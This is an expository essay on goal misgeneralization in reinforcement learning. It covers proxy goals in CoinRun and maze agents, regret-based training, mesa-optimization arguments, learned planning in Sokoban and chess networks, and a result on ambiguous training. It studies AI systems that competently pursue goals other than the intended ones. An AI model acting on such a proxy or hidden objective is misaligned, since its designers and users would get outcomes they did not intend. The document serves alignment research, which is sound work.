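# How preparing for a whole family of tasks affects goal generalization

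## Task families, goals and what is being compared

Goal generalization concerns which goal a trained agent pursues in situations unlike those it trained in. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on the platform game CoinRun, where the only reward came from a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent mostly ignored it and ran to the end, still getting past the obstacles.

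An agent prepared for many different games might not have behaved as the CoinRun agent did. If it had met many goals, it could not rely on one fixed habit and would have to find out each time what counts as success. But a lot depends on the kind of variety in training, since the CoinRun agent had trained on 100,000 different levels and still did not go for the coin.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, frame the general problem as predicting what an agent will do in environments it has never seen, given its training history. One possible outcome is that the agent runs competently to the wrong place, which the literature calls goal misgeneralization.

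### Tasks, levels and families

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment's rules then determine the next state, perhaps with some randomness, and a reward function gives a numerical reward. The agent's policy maps its observations to probabilities over actions. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return. The return is the total reward over an episode, usually with later rewards counting slightly less.

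A task is an environment with its rules, plus a reward that defines success. A level is one layout of an environment, such as a maze with the walls and a piece of cheese in particular places. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines levels and rewards separately. A level $\theta$ fixes where an episode starts and how the environment responds, and $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in that level under the reward function $R$. One can therefore score the same policy in the same maze twice, once for reaching the cheese and once for reaching the corner.

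Abdel Sadek and colleagues use "goal" to mean the reward function itself. For questions about generalization, it helps to use the word instead for the best description of what the agent's behaviour brings about, without any claim about inner wishes. In CoinRun, the agent was rewarded for getting the coin, but once the coin had moved, "get to the right-hand end" described its behaviour better than "get the coin".

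A task family is a set of tasks together with the probability of meeting each one. In practice, the tasks in a family usually share their states and actions and differ in their rewards, their dynamics (how the world responds to actions) or their starting states (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023, *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*). Researchers use the term loosely. The formalism in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) covers both tasks and levels. A "context", such as a random seed, picks out one member of a collection, and everything else about that member may depend on the context. This is mathematically convenient, but it treats a hundred thousand CoinRun levels and a hundred thousand different games as the same kind of collection.

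### Three kinds of variety

CoinRun belongs to Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games in which a seed generates each level. The seed changes the layout and look of a CoinRun level, but the rewarded goal is the same in every level.

A family can also contain many goals within one world. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, built XLand, a simulated 3D environment where the physics and controls stay the same while the rewarded states change. They compose goals from simple relations (being near, on, seeing or holding something), so one task may reward a player for holding a purple sphere near a yellow one, and another for keeping out of an opponent's sight. The terrain and the other players also change, so the goal is not the only thing that differs between tasks.

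Other families include many sets of rules. Tic-tac-toe, a chess variant and a maze differ in which moves are legal, what a move does and how the game ends, as well as in what counts as winning.

Experiments on generalization have mostly varied layout and appearance. Of the 55 test environments in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 42 vary the starting state and 29 vary the visual rendering. Only 20 vary the reward, and none varies the reward alone. So a general finding that "diverse training helps" may well provide no evidence about the effect of diverse goals.

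The kind of variety matters because of proxy goals. A proxy goal calls for nearly the same behaviour as the intended one in training, but not elsewhere. Suppose a mouse searches mazes for cheese, and the cheese is usually in the top-left corner; "go to the corner" is then a proxy for "go to the cheese". Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal:

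$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta),$$

where $\tilde R$ is the proxy. In a distinguishing level, some policy that is optimal for the proxy loses reward. With the cheese in the corner, a new maze gives the mouse more practice at finding its way and no reason at all to prefer cheese over corners. A million such mazes would be no better.

Varying the goals looks more promising, since no single destination can satisfy goals that conflict. But different goals can still share a proxy. If a hundred games had a hundred different prizes, all at the far right of the screen, "go right" would work as a proxy for the whole family.

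### Working things out in advance

When an agent is said to "reason about a family" of tasks before it acts, that reasoning may have happened during training. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with mazes. An agent trained in one maze learns the solution to that maze, while an agent trained on mazes from a broad class learns a general strategy for exploring new ones. The computationally demanding inference over possible tasks is done once, during training, and the result is stored in the network's weights. The trained agent then behaves as if it had a probabilistic model of the family, without computing one explicitly.

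The same phrase can refer to reasoning at the start of an episode about which task the agent faces. For example, a program might have a minute or two to study the rules of an unfamiliar game before its first move. It doesn't need to retain what it works out after the match ends. Many agents do both, using a method for investigating new tasks that is stored in their weights. A wrong lesson in the weights carries over to every later task, but an agent can correct a wrong guess about the present task during the episode, provided its weights have left it able to use the evidence.

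Meta-learning trains an agent on many tasks so that it adapts quickly to a new one. An outer loop adjusts the network over the whole family of tasks, and an inner loop adapts the agent to a single task. Beck and colleagues give the example of a robot chef that trains across many kitchens, so that in a new home it needs only a little experience to find the pots and learn the appliances. They also warn that a learning procedure fitted to the training tasks may generalize less well to other tasks.

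General game playing comes from an older, separate tradition. A general game player is a program that receives a formal description of a game it has not seen: the players, the opening position, the legal moves and their effects, the conditions for ending, and the value of each final outcome to each player. In competition, a referee program sends this description, which need not include the game's name, along with two time limits, for instance 90 seconds before play begins and 30 seconds for each move. The programmers cannot supply a way of judging positions tailored to the game, so these players commonly rely on run-time search, looking for good actions during play instead of applying responses fixed in training.

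In-context learning means adapting to a task from examples or feedback in the input, without changing the weights. The term became standard through *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), where it refers to the inner loop of meta-learning in a language model. The model reads an instruction or a few worked examples and continues accordingly. Agents that act can also learn in context. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) requires a model with fixed parameters to infer the task from its interaction history and choose better actions as a result. By that definition, a meta-learned agent with a memory may well be an in-context learner. The categories overlap because meta-learning is a way of training, while in-context learning is a way of adapting.

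### Stored, stated and inferred goals

The CoinRun agent had a stored goal. Its input did not specify what to pursue, so whatever goal it followed had to come from its weights. It also had no memory, so repeated failures at test time could not have changed what it pursued. A stored goal is wrong when the agent learns a proxy for the intended goal in training, and only more training can then correct it.

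XLand agents are told their goal through a description, in each observation, of the states that earn reward, but they are not shown the reward itself. When rewards vary between tasks, an agent often needs some indication of the goal, because a single policy cannot succeed at two conflicting tasks that look identical.

A stated goal goes wrong when the agent fails to act on it. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) documents this in robot models that take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. When an instruction had little training data behind it in a given scene, the models often carried out the familiar task they had learned to associate with that scene instead. They tended to do this even when the instruction was blank. Removing the familiar object considerably reduced the problem.

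An agent with an inferred goal has to work out that goal from evidence while acting. This is normal in meta-reinforcement learning, where the task's reward function is hidden and the agent sees only the rewards its own actions bring. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a case where such inference fails. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from episode to episode. During training it was often accompanied by an expert bot that visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow the bot and remember the order. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent still followed the anti-expert and accumulated negative reward, even though it could observe its past rewards.

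This is a serious problem for the natural case sketched at the start, because the agent trained on a changing task and had to find out each time what counted as success, yet it still pursued the wrong goal. Its training varied the order of the spheres but never the reliability of the partner, so "follow the partner" worked as a proxy across the entire family. An agent with a stated or inferred goal still stores a way of turning the statement or the evidence into behaviour, and that can misgeneralize too. Although this is only one agent, it shows that varying the tasks does not by itself remove the problem.

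The CoinRun agent had one goal, no memory and no description of what to pursue. The XLand agent trained on some 700,000 games, received its goal as input, could draw on its past observations, and followed a curriculum that changed as it improved. If the XLand agent were better at finding objects in unexpected places, any of these differences might be the reason. A cleaner experiment would keep the world, the network and the amount of training the same and change only whether the rewarded object differs between training tasks. A separate comparison would test the effect of telling the agent its goal.

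### Two definitions of goal misgeneralization

Langosco and colleagues say that goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent trained on a reward $R$ gets low reward in a changed environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward $R'$. They call $R$ the intended objective and $R'$ the behavioural objective.

Goal misgeneralization can be defined by comparing two explanations of the agent's path $\tau$ through the environment. The first is that the agent is pursuing some reward. Averaging the probability of the path over possible rewards gives $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$. The second is that the agent is a "device", a fixed rule for responding to inputs, and averaging over possible devices gives $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its test reward is low and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ holds on average.

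They checked the definition on a 20-by-20 grid, using paths they had constructed rather than the behaviour of a trained network. Under the definition, paths that headed reliably for the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent. The probability was 0.07 for paths that moved at random unless they happened to cross a memorized route. So the definition separates the two failures on a small grid. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, and for their video-game agents they proposed a plausible objective based on observed behaviour.

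The random paths represent a loss of capability, where the agent no longer does anything sensible. Shah and colleagues produced a real example by flipping the sphere-visiting agent's view upside down, after which it got stuck near the top of the map. An agent in that state usually scores about 0 or 1. An agent that follows the anti-expert scores far below zero, because it is still good at getting to places but goes to the wrong ones. The reward was correct and the agent did badly on it, so this failure is different from specification gaming, where an agent does well on a reward that fails to express what its designers wanted.

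Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization for any learning system, not only for reinforcement learning. A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if one can view it as performing that task well, with no further tuning. A model is capable of a task if it would need only a little tuning, compared with learning the task from scratch, to perform it well. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the test setting, the model is capable of the intended goal but its behaviour is inconsistent with that goal and consistent with some other one.

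The earlier definition, from Langosco and colleagues, does not require that the model be capable of achieving the intended goal. Suppose the coin lay on a ledge that the CoinRun agent had never learned to reach, and the agent ran to the end of the level. That definition would count this as goal misgeneralization, because the agent's reward is low and its path looks purposeful. But an agent that did pursue coins would also have missed this one. Shah and colleagues would call it a failure of capability, which seems right because the low reward can be explained without assuming a wrong goal.

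This condition matters a good deal for agents prepared for whole task families, because an unfamiliar game is quite likely to demand skills they lack. A poor score could then result from either a missing skill or the wrong goal. To tell which, an experimenter would have to show separately whether slight tuning produces the intended behaviour. There is no agreed measure of "slight", and Shah and colleagues call their definition of capability provisional.

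## Why varied tasks may favour agents that search while acting

An agent facing an unfamiliar task can use responses it learned in training, or it can search for good actions while it acts. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) argued in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that varied training tasks favour networks that search. If they are right, preparing an agent for a whole family of tasks changes how it chooses its actions. It may also affect the agent's goal, because a network that searches needs a standard for choosing among the options it finds, and that standard might differ from the reward used in training.

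Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an explicitly represented objective. This definition depends on a system's internal structure, so a bottle cap is not an optimizer even though it keeps water in a bottle. Its designer did the searching. Training is an optimizer because it searches through possible settings of a network's weights. When training produces a network that also searches, they call the network a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" being a proposed opposite of "meta") and its objective a mesa-objective. An agent's behaviour can be directed at a goal even if the agent has no internal objective of this kind.

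### Tuning in advance or searching on the spot

In this argument, each bit of optimization halves the set of policies still under consideration, so picking one policy out of 1,024 takes ten bits. Reaching a given standard of performance takes some minimum number of bits, which can come from training or from the network's own search while it acts. Training has to find responses that work in whichever task comes up, whereas a network that searches while acting only has to handle the task it faces.

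Suppose there are $N$ kinds of task, and each needs a completely different policy. Training supplies $P$ bits in total, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. It costs $f(x)$ of those bits to find a network that can do $x$ bits of search in each task. The remaining $P-f(x)$ bits go into tuning the network's responses, and training has to divide them among the $N$ tasks. The network doesn't have to divide its search in this way, because it searches afresh each time. So the total optimization applied to each task is

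$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x,$$

and training favours the $x$ that makes this largest, as long as $f(x)$ does not exceed $P$.

As a made-up example, let $P=100$ and $f(x)=x^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $x=N/2$, up to a limit of $x=10$, where building the search uses up the whole training budget.

| Kinds of task ($N$) | Best amount of search ($x$) | Tuning per task | Total per task | Total with no search |
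|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 49.5 | 50.5 | 50 |
| 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

With two kinds of task, search adds half a bit per task to the 50 that tuning alone would supply, so it is hardly worth having. With 20 kinds, all the bits come from search, and the total is 10 per task, twice what tuning alone would give. The total per task still falls as variety grows to 20 kinds, so search only reduces the loss. Beyond 20 kinds, the searching agent stays at 10 bits per task while an agent that relies on tuning keeps getting worse.

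Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model and acknowledge that $N$ is vague, because one can divide an environment into tasks at several levels of detail. This makes the model hard to apply. If one set of habits for getting past obstacles works in nearly all of CoinRun's 100,000 levels, then $N$ is close to 1 despite the number of levels. A reader of the forum version of the argument made a similar point about GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, which did well on many tasks using a single policy of predicting text. The model depends on how often a response that works in one task fails in another, and counting the tasks doesn't measure that.

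### The argument from compression

Another argument in the paper, which doesn't depend on having many tasks, is that training tends to favour simple solutions. One explanation is that a solution which uses few of a network's parameters leaves the others free to vary, so more settings of the parameters implement it and training is more likely to find one of them.

A network might have to output a path through one long, complicated maze. If the maze has a thousand junctions with two exits each, a list of every turn could take a thousand bits. A general method for finding a path through any maze is fairly short, and it doesn't get longer as the maze grows. So training that favours short descriptions might produce a solver for all mazes even though it used only one.

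Compression helps most when situations differ in their details but share a structure. For example, the same method of looking ahead applies to all chess positions. Compression would not help a network that has to memorize random noise.

Other features of training work against search. Developers have often used far more computation to train a model than to run it, which makes it attractive to do the work in advance. Penalizing slow computation also favours ready-made responses, although memory can make search easier by letting a network spread its computation over several steps. Training also improves a network gradually, so if half of a search algorithm is useless, training may never produce a complete one. Hubinger and colleagues discuss all of these features and present the overall case as a set of hypotheses about what training might favour.

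### Objections to the argument

The toy model in *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, by Hubinger and colleagues, assumes that $f(x)$, the difficulty of finding a network that can search, doesn't depend on the tasks. A commenter on the version posted to the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, thought this was plainly false for any realistic optimizer, because efficient search relies on knowledge of the problem. For example, finding the longest path through a set of linked points is hard in general, but easy if the links are one-way and never form a loop. A solver that exploits such structure needs to know about it, and acquiring that knowledge takes training.

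One of the paper's authors replied that $f$ would vary somewhat, but that environments probably differ more in how much optimization they need than in how hard it is to build an optimizer. The author conceded that the paper should claim only relative independence. The commenter had the opposite intuition, and they did not resolve the disagreement.

If training had to build the search separately for every kind of task, search would take $f(x)=Nx^2$ bits. With the same budget of 100 bits, the total per task would be $100/N - x^2 + x$. The best $x$ would then be one half for any $N$ up to 400, so adding variety would not favour search. Real task families presumably fall somewhere between this case and the one where all tasks share the same search. Board games can share a method of looking ahead, but knowing which moves are worth considering in chess is of little use in Go.

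The commenter also doubted that good performance requires search, and suggested that a very large bundle of learned heuristics might play chess well given enough capacity and training time. They discussed AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, which combines a trained network with a tree search that its programmers wrote. The author believed that the network alone played at about the level of an International Master, which is very strong but not superhuman, and suspected that it did some searching internally. The author saw the question as one of degree, because heuristics can take an agent quite far and search keeps improving on them. The commenter made the stronger claim that a bigger network with the same training could reach any level of performance on heuristics alone.

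Another participant offered a counterexample. Players take turns adding "A" or "B" to a string, and a cryptographic hash function scrambles the result after each turn. The winner depends on the first bit of the string after ten turns. It is hard to see what heuristic could help, since the hash function destroys any pattern a player could learn. The commenter accepted this and restricted the claim to "realistic" tasks, but admitted to having no definition of them. So heuristics may suffice wherever new situations resemble old ones closely enough. For an agent prepared for a task family, that depends on how much the new task differs from the training tasks.

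The objection most relevant to goals is that a broadly capable system may have no separate objective. The commenter argued that humans and meta-learned agents learn new things reasonably well without obviously having one part that holds an objective and another that pursues it. For example, someone might set out to have a family and later decide that public service is more fulfilling. A trained system could similarly apply its abilities in new domains with no single objective that explains what it does there. Another participant replied that developers might be able to force a clean separation if that proved safer, and worried that a system that could change its own objective would be dangerous. This reply is about what developers should build, so it doesn't remove the doubt about what ordinary training produces.

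Rohin Shah, later the lead author of *Goal Misgeneralization*, wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that it was unclear whether mesa-optimizers would arise in practice. Shah thought they were quite likely if developers built artificial general intelligence, because gradient descent seemed too weak an optimizer to reach that level of ability without producing a stronger one. Shah also endorsed Abram Demski's distinction between selection, where a system evaluates a range of options and picks one, and control, where a system such as a heat-seeking missile steers without being able to try the alternatives. Shah suspected that most of what people call intelligence is closer to control. If so, Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer would leave out much of what makes an agent capable.

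### Planning inside trained networks

In 2019 Shah noted that examples of mesa-optimizers were hard to find in existing systems. Since then, researchers have examined the internals of networks trained to play particular games and found that some plan ahead.

One such game is Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes around a grid onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box back, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) studies a network that carries an internal state from one step to the next. The researchers found a representation of a plan in that state that predicts the network's actions about 50 steps ahead and causally affects them. The plan gets longer and better over the first few steps of a level. The network also "paces" in cycles at the start, which gives it more time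 to compute before it commits itself, and the researchers showed that training encourages this. They used their findings to extend the network to puzzles much larger than those in its training.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains part of the mechanism. The network was trained model-free, meaning without a built-in procedure for predicting the results of actions. It nevertheless stores its plan in "path channels", which are like maps of the board, each for one direction. A high value at a square means that if a box is there, the network will push it in that channel's direction. The learned connections between channels encode how each action changes a position, and so form part of a model of the game. These connections extend the plan forwards from the boxes and backwards from the marked squares, while obstacles receive negative values.

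There is similar evidence from chess. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, analysed the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. The network treats each square much as a language model treats a word or part of a word, so researchers can examine what information it holds at each one. When they replaced the activations at individual squares, the squares involved in future moves had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of move. Some of the network's attention heads, the components that move information between squares, carried information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. A simple probe, a small predictor trained to read the network's activations, identified the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

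Jenner and colleagues chose positions where looking ahead was likely to matter, mainly tactical puzzles with a single best line of play, so the 92% figure doesn't measure how often the network looks ahead in ordinary games. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several possible lines, but that this varies a lot from position to position. Look-ahead doesn't always determine the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the tests of Jenner and colleagues on puzzles whose solutions the network had "forgotten", to see whether look-ahead had failed or something else had overridden it, and found, in the words of its subtitle, that "Learned Priors Override Look-Ahead".

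It is debatable whether this counts as search. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, a reply to the compression argument, uses the word only for processes that evaluate several candidates and return the best. Representing a future move isn't enough by that standard, though Cruz's evidence that the chess network considers several lines comes closer. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* predicts that real networks will contain a messy mixture of heuristics and search-like abilities, much like a grandmaster who has one second to choose a move and relies on instincts built up over years of slower calculation. The findings on Leela fit that description better than they fit a clean tree search with a separate objective.

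Each of these networks trained on a single game. The levels or positions varied, but the rules and the kind of success that earned reward stayed the same. These results show that planning can emerge without a family of different games, which is consistent with the compression argument, but they don't test the toy model's prediction that more variety leads to more search. A direct test would train the same network on one game and on twenty, with the same total amount of training, and compare how far ahead each version plans.

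### What the search is for

Even if varied tasks do produce networks that search, the argument doesn't predict what those networks will search for. Training can only score what a network does. Hubinger and colleagues express this with two nested optimizations:

$$\theta^{*}=\arg\max_{\theta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\right],\qquad \pi_\theta=\arg\max_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi\mid\theta)\right].$$

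A network with weights $\theta$ chooses the policy $\pi_\theta$ that does best on its internal objective $O_{\text{mesa}}$, and training chooses the weights whose policy does best on the rewarded objective $O_{\text{base}}$. The internal objective affects training only through the behaviour it produces, so training can't distinguish between two internal objectives that lead to the same behaviour.

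Suppose an agent gets a reward when a lamp lights up, and the only way to light it is to press a button and wait ten seconds. An agent whose goal is light and an agent whose goal is button presses will both press the button as often as they can. The reward comes ten seconds after the press, which shows that the lamp is what matters, but selecting on behaviour may not make the agent use that information.

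More varied tasks can help, because they may include distinguishing levels. If there were a second way to light the lamp, for instance, pressing the button would no longer always be the best policy. But Hubinger and colleagues also suggest that complex environments might favour proxies. An agent that pursues the rewarded objective directly has to work out what leads to it in each situation. Training can save the agent this work by giving it a useful proxy to pursue instead. In a more complex environment, there is more of this work to save and there are more possible proxies. For example, evolution left humans caring about things like food and company, which are much easier to pursue than the spread of their genes.

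A proxy is only useful in this way if its connection to reward is fairly stable across the family of tasks, and conflicting goals should weaken many of these connections. We can't tell from the toy model which effect is larger, because the model has no term for how well a proxy matches the reward.

A wrong objective can do more damage in an agent that searches. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot whose internal objective is to collect as much dust as possible in its vacuum cleaner. In training, the easiest way to do this is to vacuum the floor. In a new home, the robot might find that it collects more by vacuuming the soil out of a potted plant. A robot with only a fixed habit of vacuuming floors would be less likely to discover this.

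The argument so far assumes a solver with one objective built in. In *What's General-Purpose Search*, John Wentworth (2022) argued that a general solver would take its goal as an input. A route-finding algorithm, for example, accepts any starting point and any destination. This is useful even to someone who only wants to get from Los Angeles to Seattle, because the easiest way to plan a long route is to break it into shorter ones, such as Los Angeles to Sacramento, and use the same algorithm for each. Much of the knowledge that makes search efficient also doesn't depend on the goal. Motorways are fast whatever the destination, so a compact neural network would learn this once and reuse it for every route.

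An agent trained on conflicting goals seems almost to need a replaceable target. What it pursues in a new situation then depends largely on what sets that target, which could be a task description, the rewards the agent has observed, or something that merely correlated with success in training. When the sphere-visiting agent of Shah and colleagues followed the anti-expert, it could still reach spheres, whether or not it searched internally. The fault was in how it chose which sphere to visit.

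But Wentworth's reasoning also applies to agents trained on a single goal, because they too have to divide hard problems into parts. The Sokoban network plans towards the marked squares wherever they are in a level, although training only rewarded it for solving that one kind of puzzle. An agent could have a fully general solver for its intermediate targets and still have one fixed objective that those targets serve. To predict its goal in a new situation, a researcher would have to find out what sets the solver's final target, and whether that changes with the task.

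## What agents trained on one or two goals learn to pursue

CoinRun was one of four cases that Langosco and colleagues presented as the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning. In each case, they trained an agent on many levels with a correct reward, then tested it in levels where the intended goal and some simpler goal required different behaviour. Every agent had a single rewarded goal and no memory of earlier steps, so the results show which goal the weights store when more than one fits the training. Preparing an agent for a whole family of tasks is a remedy only if it improves on these results.

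### Four agents that learned a proxy

The agents saw the screen as pixels and trained for 200 million steps, usually on 100,000 levels. To find out how much variety it would take to change the agent's goal in CoinRun, the researchers trained a series of agents, varying the share of training levels in which the coin was placed at random. A share of 2%, or about 2,000 levels in a set of 100,000, greatly reduced how often the agent ran past the coin, and larger shares reduced it further.

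The agent that had never encountered a displaced coin wasn't completely indifferent to coins. It missed the coin slightly less often than a policy that treats the coin as invisible and only hits it by accident.

They also tested which proxy the agent had learned, since "move right" and "go to the wall at the end" fit the training levels equally well. When they made the end wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall. The part of the network that chooses actions, called the actor, had therefore learned to move right. A second part, the critic, estimates how much reward lies ahead, and training uses its estimates to improve the actor. The critic had learned a different proxy. It gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference.

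In the first of two maze experiments, a mouse was trained with the cheese always in the upper right corner. When the cheese was somewhere else, the mouse still went to the corner. The researchers then varied the cheese's position within a region around that corner during training. As the region grew, the mouse performed better with the cheese anywhere in the maze, but it kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, which somewhat surprised the researchers.

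In the second maze, the agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so location gave no clue to where the line was. At test time, it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, leaving out those where it had to cross the line to reach the gem. This counts as goal misgeneralization only if the designers wanted the agent to pursue lines, since the training reward was equally consistent with wanting it to pursue yellow things.

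In the fourth environment, the agent collected keys and used them up opening chests, and only opening chests earned reward. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so every key was useful. At test time there were twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it got stuck trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

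Langosco and colleagues suggest that goal misgeneralization requires training that is varied enough to produce robust skills but still lets an agent do well by pursuing a proxy for the intended goal. They expect the agent to learn the proxy when it is simpler than the intended goal or gives more frequent feedback, as keys do compared with chests. On this account, a large supply of levels helps make the problem possible, because an agent that had memorized a few levels would probably just have failed in new ones.

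### How a proxy survives in training

When no training level has a displaced coin, training doesn't correct the agent because no level penalizes the proxy. It is less obvious why a proxy survives when some training levels do penalize it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues analyse this case in terms of distinguishing levels, where a policy that is optimal for the proxy can lose reward.

Ordinary reinforcement learning aims for maximum expected value, meaning the highest average return over a fixed distribution of levels. Let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing levels in that distribution, and suppose that the return in any level lies between 0 and 1. In the non-distinguishing levels, a policy that is optimal for the proxy loses nothing. In the others it can lose at most 1. Its average return is therefore at least

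$$\max_{\pi}V^{R}(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{train}})-\alpha,$$

where $\Lambda^{\text{train}}$ is the training distribution. If 1 level in 1,000 is distinguishing, following the proxy everywhere costs at most 0.001. Training never finds an exactly optimal policy, and an error of that size may be well within what it tolerates.

The first theorem considers an agent that trains until its average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, then faces a new distribution in which a larger share $\beta$ of levels are distinguishing. Suppose that in each of these distinguishing levels, some policy that is optimal for the proxy loses more than $C$. If $\alpha$ is no larger than $\varepsilon$, training can end with a policy that perfectly pursues the proxy in the new levels and falls more than $\beta C$ short of the best return there. For instance, if $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, $C$ is 0.5, and every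 new level is distinguishing, this policy loses at most 0.001 in training but more than 0.5 in the new levels.

This theorem proves only that such a policy exists. Whether training produces it depends on what the network learns most easily, which the theorem omits by design.

The alternative that Abdel Sadek and colleagues study is minimax expected regret. Regret is the gap between the return of the best possible policy in a level and the return of the agent's policy:

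$$G^{R}(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^{R}(\pi';\theta)-V^{R}(\pi;\theta).$$

An adversary chooses the distribution of levels that maximizes the agent's average regret, and training looks for the policy that keeps this maximum as small as possible. A mouse that always runs to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there, so the adversary gives it mazes with the cheese elsewhere. Pursuing the corner as a proxy for the cheese then produces high regret, even though such mazes are rare in the original distribution.

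According to the second theorem, any policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest achievable also has a return within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible in the new distribution, however that distribution mixes the available levels. Because the policy observes which level it is in, some policy is optimal in every level and has a worst-case regret of zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that has an average regret of at most $\varepsilon$ under any distribution over the levels, including the new one.

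The guarantee relies on strong assumptions. The new levels must belong to the set the adversary can choose from, the reward must be correct even in unusual levels, and the adversary must find the worst distribution (if it doesn't, the bound gets worse in proportion to its error). When the agent can't see everything about the level, the bound must also allow for the regret that no single policy can avoid. This matters for task families with a hidden goal, because an agent that has to find out what is wanted will usually waste some time doing so.

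The arithmetic about rare levels also applies to rare tasks. If "go right" works in 999 games out of 1,000 and an agent trains on all of them equally, it loses at most 0.001 of its average return by ignoring the exception. Training on a large family of tasks can therefore do little to remove a proxy, even when the family contains a counterexample.

### Regret-based training in practice

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these ideas in three small grid worlds. The first is the maze with the cheese usually in the top-left corner. In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish, and the proxy goal is to go to the dish. The third is a version of keys and chests, with 3 keys and 10 chests in the usual levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in the distinguishing levels. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with 0% and 100% as baselines, and tested every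 agent on distinguishing levels.

Their ordinary method, which they called domain randomization, samples new levels from the fixed distribution and trains on them. It needed about 10% distinguishing levels to produce the intended goal in the corner and keys-and-chests environments, and about 1% in the dish environment. With fewer, the agents did well in ordinary levels but pursued the proxy in the distinguishing ones. CoinRun had needed around 2%, so there doesn't seem to be a general threshold. Training for much longer helped slightly in the dish environment, as one would expect if part of the problem is that training stops short of the optimum.

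The regret-based methods repeatedly sample new levels, estimate the agent's regret in each, and store those with the highest estimates for training. One method only replays the levels it has sampled. Another, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to them, so one useful level can produce many similar ones.

Both methods need an estimate of the best possible return in a level. The practical version uses the highest return the agent has achieved there. For comparison, the researchers used an "oracle" that computes the true maximum, which is possible in a grid world but not in most environments of practical interest.

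In most cases the adversary picked out distinguishing levels far more often than chance, and the agents generalized better as a result. In the corner environment with 1% distinguishing levels, where domain randomization failed, all the regret-based methods produced the intended goal. Some of them also worked with fewer distinguishing levels. ACCEL with the oracle was robust in all three environments at every share above zero, down to 1 level in 100,000. Even when there were no distinguishing levels at the start, it could succeed if its edits could create them.

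The regret estimates were too low in the keys and chests environment because they relied on the agent's best return so far. An agent that collects too many keys rarely gets a high return in a level with few chests, even by accident. Its best return was therefore a poor guide to what was possible, and neither the agent nor the adversary had a successful example to learn from. With this estimator, ACCEL did worse than domain randomization. Its flexibility seems to have hurt its performance, because it was better at following the misleading estimates.

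An adversary that chooses levels for low returns instead of high regret may settle on levels where nobody could do well, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that goal misgeneralization can survive this way of choosing levels. Another proposed remedy is to state the goal in language, which doesn't depend on finding rare levels in the same way.

### When nothing in training separates two goals

This assumes that distinguishing levels exist or that someone can make them. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a result about the case where no such levels exist. The paper is mainly about training an AI system to report its beliefs honestly, but the lemma they use is about goals in general.

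They call training ambiguous between two goals if both have exactly the same optimal policies in every training situation. They also suppose that the goals diverge substantially, meaning that in some other situation every policy that is best for the second goal is very poor for the first. Finally, they assume that the training method does not favor one perfectly capable agent over another, so it may output any agent that is optimal for the training reward throughout training. Under these assumptions, it may output an agent that pursues the second goal in new situations.

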